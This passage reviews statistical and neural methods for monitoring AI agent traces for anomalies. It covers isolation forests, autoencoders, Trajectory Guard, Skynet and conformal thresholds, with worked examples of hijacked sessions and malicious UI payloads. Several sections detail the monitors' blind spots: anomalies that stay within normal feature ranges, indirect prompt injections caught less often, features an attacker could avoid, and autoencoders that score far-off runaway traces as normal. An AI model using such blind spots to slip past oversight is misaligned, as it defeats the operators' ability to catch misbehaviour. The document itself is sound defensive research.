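On each feature, the original forest treats a value beyond the sample's range like the most extreme value in the sample, though a new trace can still stand out by being extreme on many features at once. If the support agent never made more than 12 lookups in the reference set, 40 lookups and 4,000 lookups have the same effect on the score. If no reference trace used the email tool, no tree can cut on the number of email calls. An operator should therefore add an alarm for any feature that leaves its reference range.

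Zheng and colleagues compared how well the forest and the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours detect anomalies that are already in the data. Suppose one of 90 traces is unusually long, and the gaps between the other durations range from 0.1 to 1 second. The forest is certain to rank the long trace first if it lies more than 10 seconds beyond the rest. If the gap is smaller, the result depends on how the other traces are arranged. Neighbour distance with $k=10$ needs a gap of only about 5 seconds for the same guarantee.

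The forest is weakest at detecting anomalies in the middle of the data. To detect a lone anomaly between two clusters, it needs a gap that grows with the square root of the number of normal points. A trace with 12 tool calls is this kind of anomaly if delivery questions take 3 calls and supplier claims take 21. For a group of anomalies at the edge, the required gap grows with the square of the group's size. Neighbour distance can find such a group at a smaller gap, but only if $k$ is much larger than the group. The operator has to choose $k$ without knowing the group's size, whereas the forest has no equivalent setting.

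These proofs apply only to data with one feature. Zheng and colleagues use an example of four points with two features to show that the depth no longer splits into a sum over the two sides, so a general formula may not exist.

### RIFT

Szalai and Horváth started from the same formula. Each term $d_k/\ell_k$ can be read as the apparent size of a gap seen from the trace, which shrinks with distance. For an isolated trace, one nearby gap looks large and the many distant ones look tiny, so the sum is low. RIFT extends this to several features by linking all the points with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects them without loops, and adding up the apparent sizes of the links. With one feature, this sum equals the forest's expected depth for points in the data.

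For large datasets, RIFT averages over many trees built on small samples and attaches each trace to its nearest point in each tree. This also lets it distinguish between traces at different distances beyond the reference range. With reference durations of 10 to 13 seconds, a new 30-second trace gets a sum of 1.16 and a 3,000-second trace gets 1.00, while the isolation forest gives both 1.83. This distinction would be useful for novelty detection, but Szalai and Horváth fitted and scored RIFT on the same data, anomalies included, so their tests don't measure how well it handles new traces.

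In those tests, RIFT and the isolation forest had practically the same average AUROC over a wide collection of datasets, 0.7634 and 0.7632. RIFT was much less sensitive to the random seed, which moved its AUROC by about 0.14%, compared with about 2.1% for the forest. An operator who refits a forest every week may see traces move up or down the ranking by chance alone. However, RIFT ran 10 to 30 times slower on some datasets with many features, and it relies on straight-line distance, so the scaling of features matters again.

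### A test on screens generated by agents

*AegisUI* (Uddin and Hajira, 2026) tested an isolation forest on agents that design their own user interfaces. Such an agent outputs a payload, a structured description of buttons, forms and data fields that the user's device turns into a screen. A valid payload can still be an attack, for example if a button labelled "View invoice" deletes the user's account.

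They found no public data of this kind, so they wrote a program that generated 3,000 normal payloads and made 1,000 malicious ones by altering normal payloads. The attacks included fake password fields, displays connected to confidential data and buttons with misleading labels. They represented each payload with 18 features, such as the number of components, the depth of nesting and the number of sensitive words. The test set had 600 normal payloads and 200 malicious ones.

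| Detector | Training data | Attacks caught | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Normal and malicious, no labels | 87 of 200 | 28 of 600 | 0.822 |
| Autoencoder | Normal only | 147 of 200 | 39 of 600 | 0.863 |
| Random forest | Normal and malicious, with labels | 148 of 200 | 3 of 600 | 0.952 |

The autoencoder is a neural network that reconstructs each payload and uses the reconstruction error as the score. The random forest is an ordinary classifier trained on labelled attacks, not a type of isolation forest.

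The comparison is unfair to the isolation forest. A quarter of its training data was malicious, so a sample of 256 would contain about 64 attacks, which breaks the assumption that anomalies are few. The autoencoder trained only on normal payloads. The detectors also used different thresholds, and the isolation forest raised fewer false alarms than the autoencoder. The gap in AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is much smaller than the gap in recall. A fairer test would fit both detectors to the same normal payloads and compare them at the same false-positive rate.

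Uddin and Hajira also point out that the isolation forest misses attacks whose features stay within the normal range, such as a payload with one or two altered buttons. Cleaner training data wouldn't fix this. One feature was meant to catch these attacks by counting harmless labels on risky actions, but it divides the count by the number of components, so one mislabeled button among 20 components gives a value of only 0.05. Using the raw count would avoid this dilution.

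If one payload in 500 were malicious, as in the earlier example of hijacked sessions, these rates would give a precision of about 2% for the isolation forest and the autoencoder, and about 23% for the random forest. Real traffic would probably be harder to classify. The normal payloads come from templates for five kinds of application and use only ten types of component, so they vary less than real screens, and a real system may raise more false alarms. The attacks are also easy to detect with these features, because the program inserts words such as "password" and "credit card" and one of the features counts those words. An attacker who knew the features could avoid triggering them, but Uddin and Hajira did not test this.

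## Scores learned by neural networks

An operator can pass the text of each step through a pretrained general embedding model, then apply Mahalanobis distance, neighbour distance or an isolation forest to the resulting vectors. Alternatively, the operator can train a network on the reference traces to produce the score directly, as Uddin and Hajira did with their autoencoder for generated screens.

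A borrowed embedding works with few traces, but it reflects general similarity of meaning, which may not be what matters for this agent. A trained network can learn regularities such as the usual order of steps, but it needs more traces and may need retraining when the agent changes. Training a network doesn't always improve results. Zavrak tried several attack classifiers on the same borrowed embeddings. Ensembles of decision trees reached an AUROC of 0.975, while the best neural network did no better than plain logistic regression. Although these were classifiers rather than novelty scores, the result suggests scoring borrowed embeddings with a simple method first and keeping a trained network only if it does better.

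### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder consists of an encoder $f$, which compresses a feature vector $x$ into a shorter list of numbers called the bottleneck, and a decoder $g$, which tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. Training minimises the rebuilding error on the reference traces. The error on a new trace is its novelty score:

$$s(x)=\lVert x-g(f(x))\rVert^2 .$$

For an autoencoder's reconstruction error to work as a novelty score, it should rise as traces become rarer in the reference set, as *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) explains. But training only lowers the error on reference traces, and nothing ensures that it is high on other traces.

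In the earlier example, tool calls and tokens, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, have a correlation of 0.9. The best linear autoencoder with a single number in its bottleneck stores the average of the two features and outputs that average for both. It turns (1, −1) into (0, 0), a squared error of 2, so it detects that the trace doesn't fit the correlation. It rebuilds (2, 2) perfectly, which is fine because that trace is unremarkable. But it also rebuilds (20, 20) perfectly, so a runaway agent 20 standard deviations above average on both features would get a score of zero, although its squared Mahalanobis distance is 421.

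Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that every linear autoencoder perfectly reconstructs some points arbitrarily far from the training data. Many nonlinear networks behave similarly because their units output zero below some input level and rise linearly above it. Far enough from the reference data, moving further away switches no more units on or off, so the network is linear there. Units whose output levels off for very low and very high inputs mostly avoid this problem, but they can leave a band of low reconstruction error between two clusters. For the shop, that band might include a trace with 12 tool calls, between delivery questions with 3 and supplier claims with 21.

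Bouman and Heskes also trained an autoencoder on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, then searched its bottleneck for points with low reconstruction error. They found an image that resembles none of the three digits but has an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any normal image was 8.47. They had to search for this image, so ordinary anomalies may not fall in such low-error regions. The problem appeared only with some choices of digits and some random seeds, and in some cases the low-error regions vanished and reappeared during training. An operator who has only normal traces can't tell from the errors on those traces whether the detector will fail. Bouman and Heskes recommend that users search their own autoencoders for anomalies with low error.

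Scoring the bottleneck values as well partly solves this problem. In the linear example, the stored average is 20 for the runaway agent and rarely above 3 for normal traces. This method is less reliable in nonlinear networks, because an anomaly can have the same bottleneck values as normal data.

If the bottleneck is too large, the network can rebuild almost anything, but if it is too small, the network loses legitimate variation and normal traces get high scores. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) repeated the digit experiment and raised AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893 by widening the bottleneck from two numbers to nine.

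They also show that a novelty score can be lower for anomalous inputs than for normal ones. They trained a variational autoencoder on sharp photographs and tested whether it could detect blurred ones. This type of autoencoder adds noise to the bottleneck and keeps its values close to a normal distribution. The network lost fine detail when it rebuilt images. Strongly blurred photographs have little fine detail, so it rebuilt them more accurately than sharp ones. Its AUROC for blur was 0.133, far below the chance level of 0.5. An autoencoder could likewise give a looping trace too low a score, as a density model can.

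Yamaç and colleagues address this problem by deliberately damaging normal images during training. The network learns to output something close to the clean image and far from the damaged one. Across 16 tests with different kinds of damage, this method had an average AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.504 for an ordinary autoencoder. The improvement extended to rain and underwater images, which the training did not include. To apply this method to traces, an operator would have to choose realistic damage, such as a swapped step or a changed account number.

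### One-class training

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, objected that autoencoders learn to compress data rather than to detect anomalies. Their method, Deep SVDD, trains a network $\phi$ to map all reference data close to one point $c$ by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \phi(x_i)-c\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{l}\lVert W_l\rVert^2 ,$$

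where $W_l$ are the weights of layer $l$ and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training keeps them small. The novelty score of a new trace is its squared distance from $c$.

This objective has a useless solution in which every trace gets the same score. A network whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every input, and if that output equals $c$, the first term is zero as well. According to the survey *One-Class Classification* (2021), the usual precautions are to fix $c$ before training and to leave out bias terms. These are constants added to the network's units, and they let it output $c$ for any input. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists this collapse first among the method's problems.

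Complete collapse is easy to notice because all the scores are equal, but partial collapse is harder to detect. The network has to map delivery questions and supplier claims to the same point, and it can easily do so by ignoring the number of tool calls, the feature that most clearly separates them. A delivery question that takes 21 calls could then look normal. The method works only if the network keeps some feature that is stable across normal traces and different in bad ones.

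Results in other fields are mixed. In figures compiled by Yamaç and colleagues, Deep SVDD beat an isolation forest on CIFAR-10 photographs (AUROC 0.648 against 0.555) but lost to it on a dataset of heart-rhythm records (F1 0.35 against 0.53). A list of behavioural summaries is probably more like the heart records than the photographs.

### Matching a trace to its task

Contrastive training teaches a network which items belong together. For agents, one part of the network turns the task into a vector $t$ and another turns the trace into a vector $v$. Training compares the task's own trace, $v^+$, with the trace of some other task, $v^-$, and minimises

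$$\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert t-v^+\rVert-\lVert t-v^-\rVert+1\bigr).$$

This loss reaches zero once the wrong trace is at least one unit farther from the task than the right one. The distance between a new trace and its task can then serve as a score. Unlike the other scores, it can flag a trace that would be normal for a different task. For example, it can flag an agent's export of customer records in response to a delivery question, even if the agent routinely exports records for other tasks.

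The score depends on what the network had to learn to tell the right trace for a task from wrong ones. If the wrong traces come from other tasks chosen at random, the subject is often enough to tell them apart. For example, a complaint about a kettle fits a trace that issues a refund better than one that gives a delivery date. The network doesn't have to learn whose account should receive the refund, so it may score a refund to a thief's account as a perfect match.

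*Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) proves a general version of this. Suppose the data consist of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the training objective depends only on $x_1$. If a network keeps no more information than its objective requires, its output vector $z$ contains no information about $x_2$, so no score computed from $z$ can detect a change in $x_2$, even if the reference set contains only normal values of $x_2$. In one of the paper's examples, a network trained without labels on images of faces made little use of the eyebrows and mouth, so it was poorly suited to detecting unfamiliar expressions.

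Real networks only approximate the theorem's assumption, and the parts of a trace are seldom fully independent. It is still worth adding a separate feature for anything the network does not need to learn for its training task, such as whether the refund account belongs to the customer. Yang and colleagues also warn that this problem is hard to see in common tests, where normal and anomalous examples come from different datasets. Such examples differ in many ways, so a detector can succeed without the feature that matters.

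Contrastive pre-training on normal sessions also did little to improve Zavrak's classifiers. With a tenth of the attack labels, a pre-trained network reached an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.800 for the same network without pre-training. With all the labels, the two networks had nearly equal AUROCs.

### Trajectory Guard

*Trajectory Guard*, published in January 2026, combines contrastive training with reconstruction. It was trained on 5,752 good traces, some written as plain-language steps for banking or telecom customers and others as structured tool calls. One part of the network turns the task into 128 numbers. A recurrent network reads the steps in order and updates a running summary, also 128 numbers long. A decoder then reconstructs the steps from that summary. The training loss is the contrastive loss plus half the reconstruction error.

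The main test had 1,000 good traces and 836 anomalous ones. GPT-5 made the anomalies by inserting one to three unsuitable steps into good traces. In one telecom example, it added "Search for new applications to download" to a request about roaming and phone upgrades. The three baselines did not use the task, and they averaged the step embeddings, which can dilute the effect of a single bad step. One of them, a one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around most of the reference data.

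| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

About 46% of the test traces were anomalous, so flagging every trace would give an F1 of 0.63. The isolation forest and the support vector machine had lower F1 scores, and their precision was no better than picking traces at random. The variational autoencoder's F1 was only slightly higher than 0.63, at 0.69, but its precision and recall imply that it flagged only about 8% of good traces.

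By the same calculation, Trajectory Guard flagged about 5% of good traces. At that rate, its precision in the first worked example would be between 3% and 4%, hardly better than that of the detector in the example.

The paper also reports that the network's F1 on a balanced validation set was 0.75 when trained with the reconstruction loss alone, 0.82 with the contrastive loss alone and 0.92 with both. Flagging every trace would score 0.67 on such a set, so reconstruction alone added little. Much of the improvement over the baselines therefore seems to come from comparing the trace with its task.

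F1 fell from 0.96 on traces of two to five steps to 0.87 on traces of eleven or more. The paper attributes this to the fixed summary of 128 numbers, which can't hold all of a long trace, so long valid traces have high reconstruction errors and cause false alarms. An operator could reduce the false alarms by setting a separate threshold for long traces.

The test anomalies may also have been unusually easy to catch. The paper set the threshold to maximise F1 on a validation set whose anomalies GPT-5 had made in the same way as the test anomalies. The network learned only from good traces, but the threshold was chosen using examples of the kinds of faults in the test. The paper acknowledges a risk of circularity and adds tests on two outside collections, where the detector caught 86% of 3,802 attacks and 92% of 184 failures. Neither test included normal traces, so these figures can't show whether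 the detector separates good traces from bad, since a detector that flagged everything would have caught 100%. One of the collections, RAS-Eval, does provide normal runs, and Zavrak used 605 of them.

### Skynet

In *Skynet*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (September 2026) describe a detector that turns each trace into a graph. Every step is a node labelled with the agent's role, the type of action, the tool and whether the step succeeded. Links show which step came first, which agent delegated to which and where data went. One neural network encodes the labels and another encodes the shape of the graph.

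Both networks train contrastively, comparing traces with each other instead of with tasks. For each normal trace, the negative examples are other normal traces and altered copies of that trace. In each altered copy, an agent breaks one rule that normal runs follow, by acting outside its role, using data from an unusual source, skipping a hand-off or retrying far too often. Training pushes these copies away from the original and pulls harmless variations closer, such as a trace with two independent steps swapped. This partly answers Yang and colleagues' objection, because the networks have to keep whatever information reveals these four kinds of violation, though they aren't specifically trained to detect any other kind.

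After training on 4,494 normal traces, the system groups their vectors into 150 clusters. A new trace's score is its squared distance to the nearest cluster centre, and the threshold is a high percentile of the training traces' scores. On 562 new normal traces, the system raised 5 false alarms (0.89%). The table compares it with a generic graph autoencoder, which raised 12.

| Source of anomalies | Number of traces | Recall, Skynet | Recall, graph autoencoder |
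|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, safety tests | 111 | 100% | 99.1% |
| AgentErrorBench, failures without an attacker | 200 | 100% | 98.5% |
| ATBench, mixed attacks and failures | 497 | 82.7% | 84.3% |

Skynet caught 89.4% of all 808 anomalies. Zhang and colleagues give the autoencoder 86.9%, but its three results combine to about 90%. Skynet's advantage is therefore mainly that it raised fewer false alarms, 5 against the autoencoder's 12, and those counts are small. With only five false alarms, Skynet's underlying false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%. If the measured rate of 0.89% held at the company with 5,000 sessions a day, precision would be about 17%, much better than Trajectory Guard's 3% to 4%.

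Skynet's result probably overstates how well it detects anomalies. The normal traces all come from one collection of household, science and shopping tasks, and the anomalies come from three others. Zhang and colleagues chose separately published datasets to avoid designing the test around their detector, but a trace from another collection may look unusual because of its tools or format, whether or not anything went wrong. ATBench contains about 500 safe traces that could have shown whether this affected the result, but the test didn't include them. Zavrak trained classifiers on labelled examples to separate ATBench's safe and unsafe traces, and the best reached an AUROC of only 0.784. It caught 61% of the unsafe traces and flagged 21% of the safe ones. Skynet's much better result without labels may partly reflect the difference between collections, although the two systems also use different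 features.

Recall was lowest for attacks that change the shape of a run least. In ATBench, Skynet caught 95% of direct prompt injections, where the user's own message contains the malicious instructions, but only 74% of indirect ones, where the instructions are hidden in something the agent reads. The hijacked sessions in the first worked example are indirect injections. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding content checks for such attacks.

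Replacing the 150 clusters with a single centre lowered recall from 94.8% to 65.6% at the same false-positive rate, which supports the concern about one-class methods that map every normal trace to one point. Removing either the graph-shape network or the rule-breaking copies lowered recall by only about four points. Those smaller differences could be chance, since the full system's recall was 94.8% in this experiment but 89.4% in the main test on the same data.

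Skynet takes about 0.08 seconds to score a completed trace. It can also score a run after each step, in 0.1 seconds or less on average, so an operator could stop a suspicious run before it finishes.

### Learning from labelled faults

*TrajAD* fine-tunes Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on a balanced collection of 63,484 normal and artificially faulty traces. The faults are failed tasks, wasted steps and runs that continue when they should stop. The model classifies a trace as normal or faulty and identifies the first faulty step. Because it is trained on examples of anomalies and doesn't measure distance from normal behaviour, it is not a pure novelty score.

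Fine-tuning on labeled traces raised the F1 score, averaged over normal and anomalous traces, from 70.4% to 81.8%. It raised the score for identifying the exact faulty step much more, from 5.5% to 53.8%. An operator could run such a model on the traces a novelty score has flagged, to help a reviewer decide where to start reading.

*TrajAD* also tested a version trained without any household tasks. On those tasks, its F1 was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% for a version whose training included them, but its score for finding the exact step was 38.3%, compared with 52.5%. The three kinds of fault were the same as in training, so the test did not measure how well the model would detect a kind of misbehaviour absent from its training examples.

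## Heavy-tailed data and the choice of threshold

The textbook threshold for Mahalanobis distance assumes the features of ordinary traces are normally distributed. But agent data have heavy tails, meaning a few ordinary runs are many times longer or more expensive than the typical one.

### How heavy the tails are

Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, recorded 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex.

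| Per session | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 25 | 101 | 176 | 1,438 |
| Cost | $0.61 | $9.70 | $13.40 | $178 |
| Elapsed time | 5.1 minutes | 8.2 hours | 5.9 hours | 206.5 hours |

The mean elapsed time is higher than the 90th percentile because a few sessions stayed open for days. Waiting for the developer's next message took up 92% of the total time, so a duration feature should leave those waits out. The tail remains even without them, as tools ran for 15 seconds in the median session and for 6.9 hours at the 99th percentile.

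Microsoft's production data look similar. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) reports that a research agent made a median of 13 model calls per session, with a 99th percentile of 160. For a coding agent, the median was 14 logged events and the 99th percentile was 963.

Separating the traces by task removes only part of this variation. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 coding tasks. For the same model and task, the most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. Some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same task. The more expensive runs viewed and edited the same files more often, so the tail includes runs with wasted work as well as runs on hard tasks.

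Taking logarithms helps a great deal. If the logarithm of cost were normally distributed, the 90th percentile would lie 1.28 standard deviations above the median and the 99th 2.33 above. The costs in the table fit this well, because the two percentiles imply nearly the same standard deviation, 2.41 and 2.44. In dollars, a distribution of this shape has a standard deviation of about $200, so a $178 session, at the 99th percentile, is less than one standard deviation above the mean.

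Tool calls per session fit a lognormal distribution less well. A lognormal curve fitted to their median and 90th percentile puts 0.4% of sessions above 1,438 calls, but the actual share is 1%. An operator should therefore check the far tail even after taking logarithms.

Some agent data may have infinite variance. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) fits power laws to events in multi-agent systems, such as delegations and revisions, with exponents from 2.16 to 2.71. Under the usual definition, a power law with an exponent below 3 has infinite variance. The covariance matrix of a reference set is still finite, but the variances in it tend to increase as the set grows.

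### False alarms from the textbook cutoff

For two normally distributed features, 0.1% of ordinary traces have a squared Mahalanobis distance $D^2$ above 13.8. Suppose the features instead follow a t distribution with $\nu=3$ degrees of freedom, a standard model of heavy tails, with the same average $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. One can generate such a trace by drawing $z$ from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, then stretching it by a random factor:

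$$x=\mu+\sqrt{\frac{\nu-2}{V}}\;z .$$

Here $V$ follows a chi-square distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom, and the factor $\nu-2$ keeps the covariance equal to $\Sigma$. The squared distance is then $D^2=(\nu-2)\,Q/V$, where $Q=z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, so that $P(Q>q)=e^{-q/2}$. For a given $V$, the probability that $D^2$ exceeds a cutoff $c$ is $e^{-cV/(2(\nu-2))}$. Averaging over $V$ with the standard formula $E[e^{-tV}]=(1+2t)^{-\nu/2}$ gives

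$$P(D^2>c)=\left(1+\frac{c}{\nu-2}\right)^{-\nu/2}=(1+c)^{-3/2}\quad\text{for }\nu=3.$$

At $c=13.8$ this is $14.8^{-3/2}$, or 1.75%. Among 5,000 normal traces a day, the cutoff produces 88 false alarms instead of 5.

| Intended false-positive rate | Cutoff for $D^2$ | Actual rate | False alarms a day, intended | False alarms a day, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.0 | 5.4% | 250 | 270 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 3.1% | 50 | 153 |
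| 0.1% | 13.8 | 1.75% | 5 | 88 |
| 0.01% | 18.4 | 1.2% | 0.5 | 58 |

An operator who checks the detector at 5%, where the cutoff is nearly right, would conclude that the normal assumption holds. At 0.1%, however, the false-alarm rate is 17.5 times too high. If the detector caught 8 hijacked sessions a day, its precision would be 8% instead of 62%.

The correct cutoff for a rate of 0.1% is 99, since $100^{-3/2}=0.001$, but using it lowers recall. In the earlier example, the trace with many calls and few tokens had a $D^2$ of 20. About one normal trace in 22,000 would exceed that under a normal distribution, but about one in 96 does under this t distribution, so the detector can no longer flag that trace without also flagging about 50 normal ones a day.

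### How extreme traces distort the covariance

The calculation above assumed that the operator knew the true covariance matrix. In practice, the operator estimates it from the reference set, and extreme traces in that set inflate the estimate. This can mask other anomalies, or even the extreme traces themselves. Isolation forests reduce the same masking effect by using small samples.

Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the reference traces lies at one point, $a$ standard deviations from the average of the rest, perhaps because a faulty tool sent many runs into the same loop. These traces pull the average towards themselves and inflate the variance in their direction. Their own squared distance becomes

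$$D^2=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,a^2}{1+\varepsilon a^2},$$

which can never exceed $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$. If the loops make up 10% of the reference set, their $D^2$ stays below 9 however extreme they are, so with two features they never reach the cutoff of 13.8.

A smaller share of outliers in the reference traces can still hide milder anomalies. If 1% of the reference traces lie 20 standard deviations out, their $D^2$ is 79 and the detector still catches them. But a trace 5 standard deviations out in the same direction has a $D^2$ of 4.7 instead of 25, so the detector misses it.

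*Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) gives an example of masking in real data, using 13 chemical measurements of 59 Italian wines. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance flagged none of the wines. With a robust version, fitted so that outliers have little influence, seven clearly stood out.

### The minimum covariance determinant

Their robust version uses the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which estimates the average and covariance from the $h$ most tightly grouped traces. The determinant of a covariance matrix measures the volume of the corresponding ellipsoid, so the method looks for the $h$ traces with the smallest ellipsoid. Checking every subset would take far too long, so the usual algorithm, FastMCD, searches as follows.

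1. Choose $h$, for example 75% of the reference traces.
2. Draw a few traces at random, one more than the number of features, and compute their average and covariance matrix.
3. Measure the distance of every reference trace from that average, keep the $h$ closest, and recompute the average and covariance from them. Repeating this step never increases the determinant.
4. Start again from many random draws, repeating step 3 twice for each. Continue with the ten best results until their determinants stop falling, and keep the smallest.
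5. Scale up the covariance matrix, because the central traces vary less than the full set. Then recompute both estimates from all the traces within a chi-square cutoff, usually the 97.5% one.

The breakdown point is the share of traces that can take arbitrary values before the estimate becomes useless. It is about 50% if $h$ is half of the traces, and 25% if $h$ is three quarters. A higher breakdown point makes the estimate noisier. With ten features and $h$ at one half, the variances from step 4 are as noisy as ordinary estimates from about a fifth of the data. After step 5, they are as noisy as ordinary estimates from 82% of the data, which is a small loss for a company with 150,000 traces.

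Computing time matters more at that size. *Applications of robust estimators of covariance in examination of inter-laboratory study data* (2018) mentions successful uses of FastMCD on about 10,000 points, and *Real-time outlier detection for large datasets by RT-DetMCD* (2019) presents a faster variant. The company could also fit the estimator to a random sample of 10,000 of its traces.

Agent features can break the method in two ways. If 80% of traces contain no refund, the algorithm can choose a subset with no refunds. The refund count then has zero variance and needs a separate rule, as does the count for a tool that no reference trace used. The method also assumes that the traces form a single cluster. If 60% of them are delivery questions and 40% are supplier claims, a subset of half the traces may contain only delivery questions, and every supplier claim then looks like an outlier.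 Fitting each task separately avoids this.

A robust fit also doesn't fix the chi-square cutoff, which Hubert and colleagues say often flags too many observations. With the t distribution above, MCD fits the central traces, so its covariance matrix is about 2.6 times smaller than the true one. Every $D^2$ is then 2.6 times larger, and the cutoff of 13.8 flags about 6% of normal traces instead of 1.75%. The robust fit improves the ranking when outliers distort the covariance, but the operator has to set the threshold another way.

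### Adjusting the covariance for each input

In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) address the same distortion in image detectors without discarding training data. They argue that outliers in the training set inflate the variance in certain directions, so images that differ from the training data in those directions look normal. They correct this by adjusting the covariance matrix for each new image.

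They first divide the image's feature vector by its length, as Mahalanobis++ does. They then take the part of the vector that lies in low-variance directions, $f_r$, and compute

$$(x-\mu_k)^\top\left(\Sigma-f_r f_r^\top\right)^{-1}(x-\mu_k)$$

for each class average $\mu_k$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within classes. The score is the square root of the smallest result.

The table shows the share of foreign images that each method missed when the threshold flagged 5% of normal images.

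| Network | Mahalanobis distance | Neighbour distance | Dynamic calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, average of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 52.9% | 29.2% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 80.6% | 57.5% | 51.8% |
| ViT, ImageNet | 27.1% | 34.4% | 26.9% |

The gains are large on two of these networks, but the per-image adjustment may not be the cause. When Guo and colleagues added only that adjustment to a Mahalanobis distance on normalised vectors, the share missed changed by at most 1.4 percentage points, and it rose in two of four tests. The larger gains came after they also switched to the within-class covariance or restricted the adjustment to low-variance directions. They didn't test the within-class covariance without the adjustment.

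The mathematics also casts doubt on their explanation, which is that shrinking the variance makes the distance more sensitive. Write $r=x-\mu_k$ and $p=f_r^\top\Sigma^{-1}f_r$. The adjusted squared distance equals

$$r^\top\Sigma^{-1}r-\frac{(f_r^\top\Sigma^{-1}r)^2}{p-1}.$$

Guo and colleagues found $p$ well above 1 on ImageNet, so the adjustment shortens the distance there instead of lengthening it. All their tests used images. MCD is easier to justify for agent traces because its behaviour with outliers is well understood.

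### Effects on other scores

Heavy tails also affect scores that don't use a covariance matrix. Neighbour distance is affected because adding data doesn't fill the tail. If a feature follows a power law with an exponent of 2.2, the largest value in the reference set is typically about 1.8 times the second largest, however many traces there are. Extreme but legitimate traces therefore still look isolated as the reference set grows. They can score higher than a session that used few resources but lies just outside a tight cluster. Isolation forests also tend to miss such sessions, according to *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection* (2019).

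An isolation forest wastes cuts on the tail of session cost, as it does with raw output sizes. A sample of 256 coding sessions will usually include at least one that cost more than $178. When it does, at least 92% of the first cuts on cost fall above $13.40, where only a tenth of the sessions lie.

An autoencoder is trained to minimise squared error, so the largest traces dominate its training. If costs are not log-transformed, a 10% error on a $178 session adds about 850 times as much to the training loss as a 100% error on a $0.61 session. The network learns to reconstruct the expensive sessions and may reconstruct the ordinary ones poorly.

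Using ranks instead of values avoids these problems. ECOD, a baseline in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025), uses each feature's rank in the reference set to measure how far into the tail it lies, then adds up the results. But because ECOD treats features separately, it can't detect unusual combinations of them.

For expensive sessions, an unusual combination of measurements, such as many calls with few tokens, may be more informative than the session's size. *Polar Depth for Potentially Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) tests a score designed for heavy-tailed data. In simulations, the score was about as good as a rival method at finding anomalies in the bulk of the data and clearly better in the tail.

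### Thresholds from held-out traces

The operator can avoid assuming any distribution by setting the threshold from normal traces that played no part in fitting the score. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse this method. The operator scores $n$ held-out normal traces, giving $s_1,\dots,s_n$. A new trace with score $s$ then gets the conformal p-value

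$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s\}}{n+1},$$

where the numerator is one plus the number of held-out traces that score at least as high. The operator flags the trace if $p$ is at most the chosen level $\alpha$.

The probability of flagging a normal trace is then at most $\alpha$, whatever the score and however heavy its tail. The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the held-out traces and the new normal trace are equally likely to appear in any order. The new trace's score is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so the probability that it falls in the top fraction $\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$.

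With $n$ held-out traces, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. A level of 0.1% therefore needs at least 999 held-out traces, because with fewer the operator could never flag anything. With exactly 999, a new trace is flagged only if it scores above all of them, so the threshold is the highest held-out score, which varies greatly from one sample to another.

The guarantee holds on average over possible held-out sets, but an operator has only one. For continuous scores, Bates and colleagues show that the actual false-positive rate follows a beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. At a level of 0.1% and 5,000 normal traces a day, this gives the following results.

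| Held-out traces | Average false alarms a day | Exceeded by the unluckiest 5% of operators |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 5 | 15 |
| 9,999 | 5 | 8 |
| 99,999 | 5 | 6 |

Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values so that, with a chosen confidence, they are valid for the operator's own held-out set at every significance level at once. With 1,000 held-out traces and 90% confidence, the adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046. Lowering it to 0.001 at the same confidence takes about 4,600 traces.

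Exchangeability can fail even when the agent hasn't changed. If the same customers appear in the fitting set and the held-out set, the held-out scores may be lower than a new customer's would be. Holding out all of a customer's traces together avoids this. Exchangeability also fails when the agent's work changes over time. *ConfHit* (2026) mentions extensions for cases where the mix of inputs shifts.

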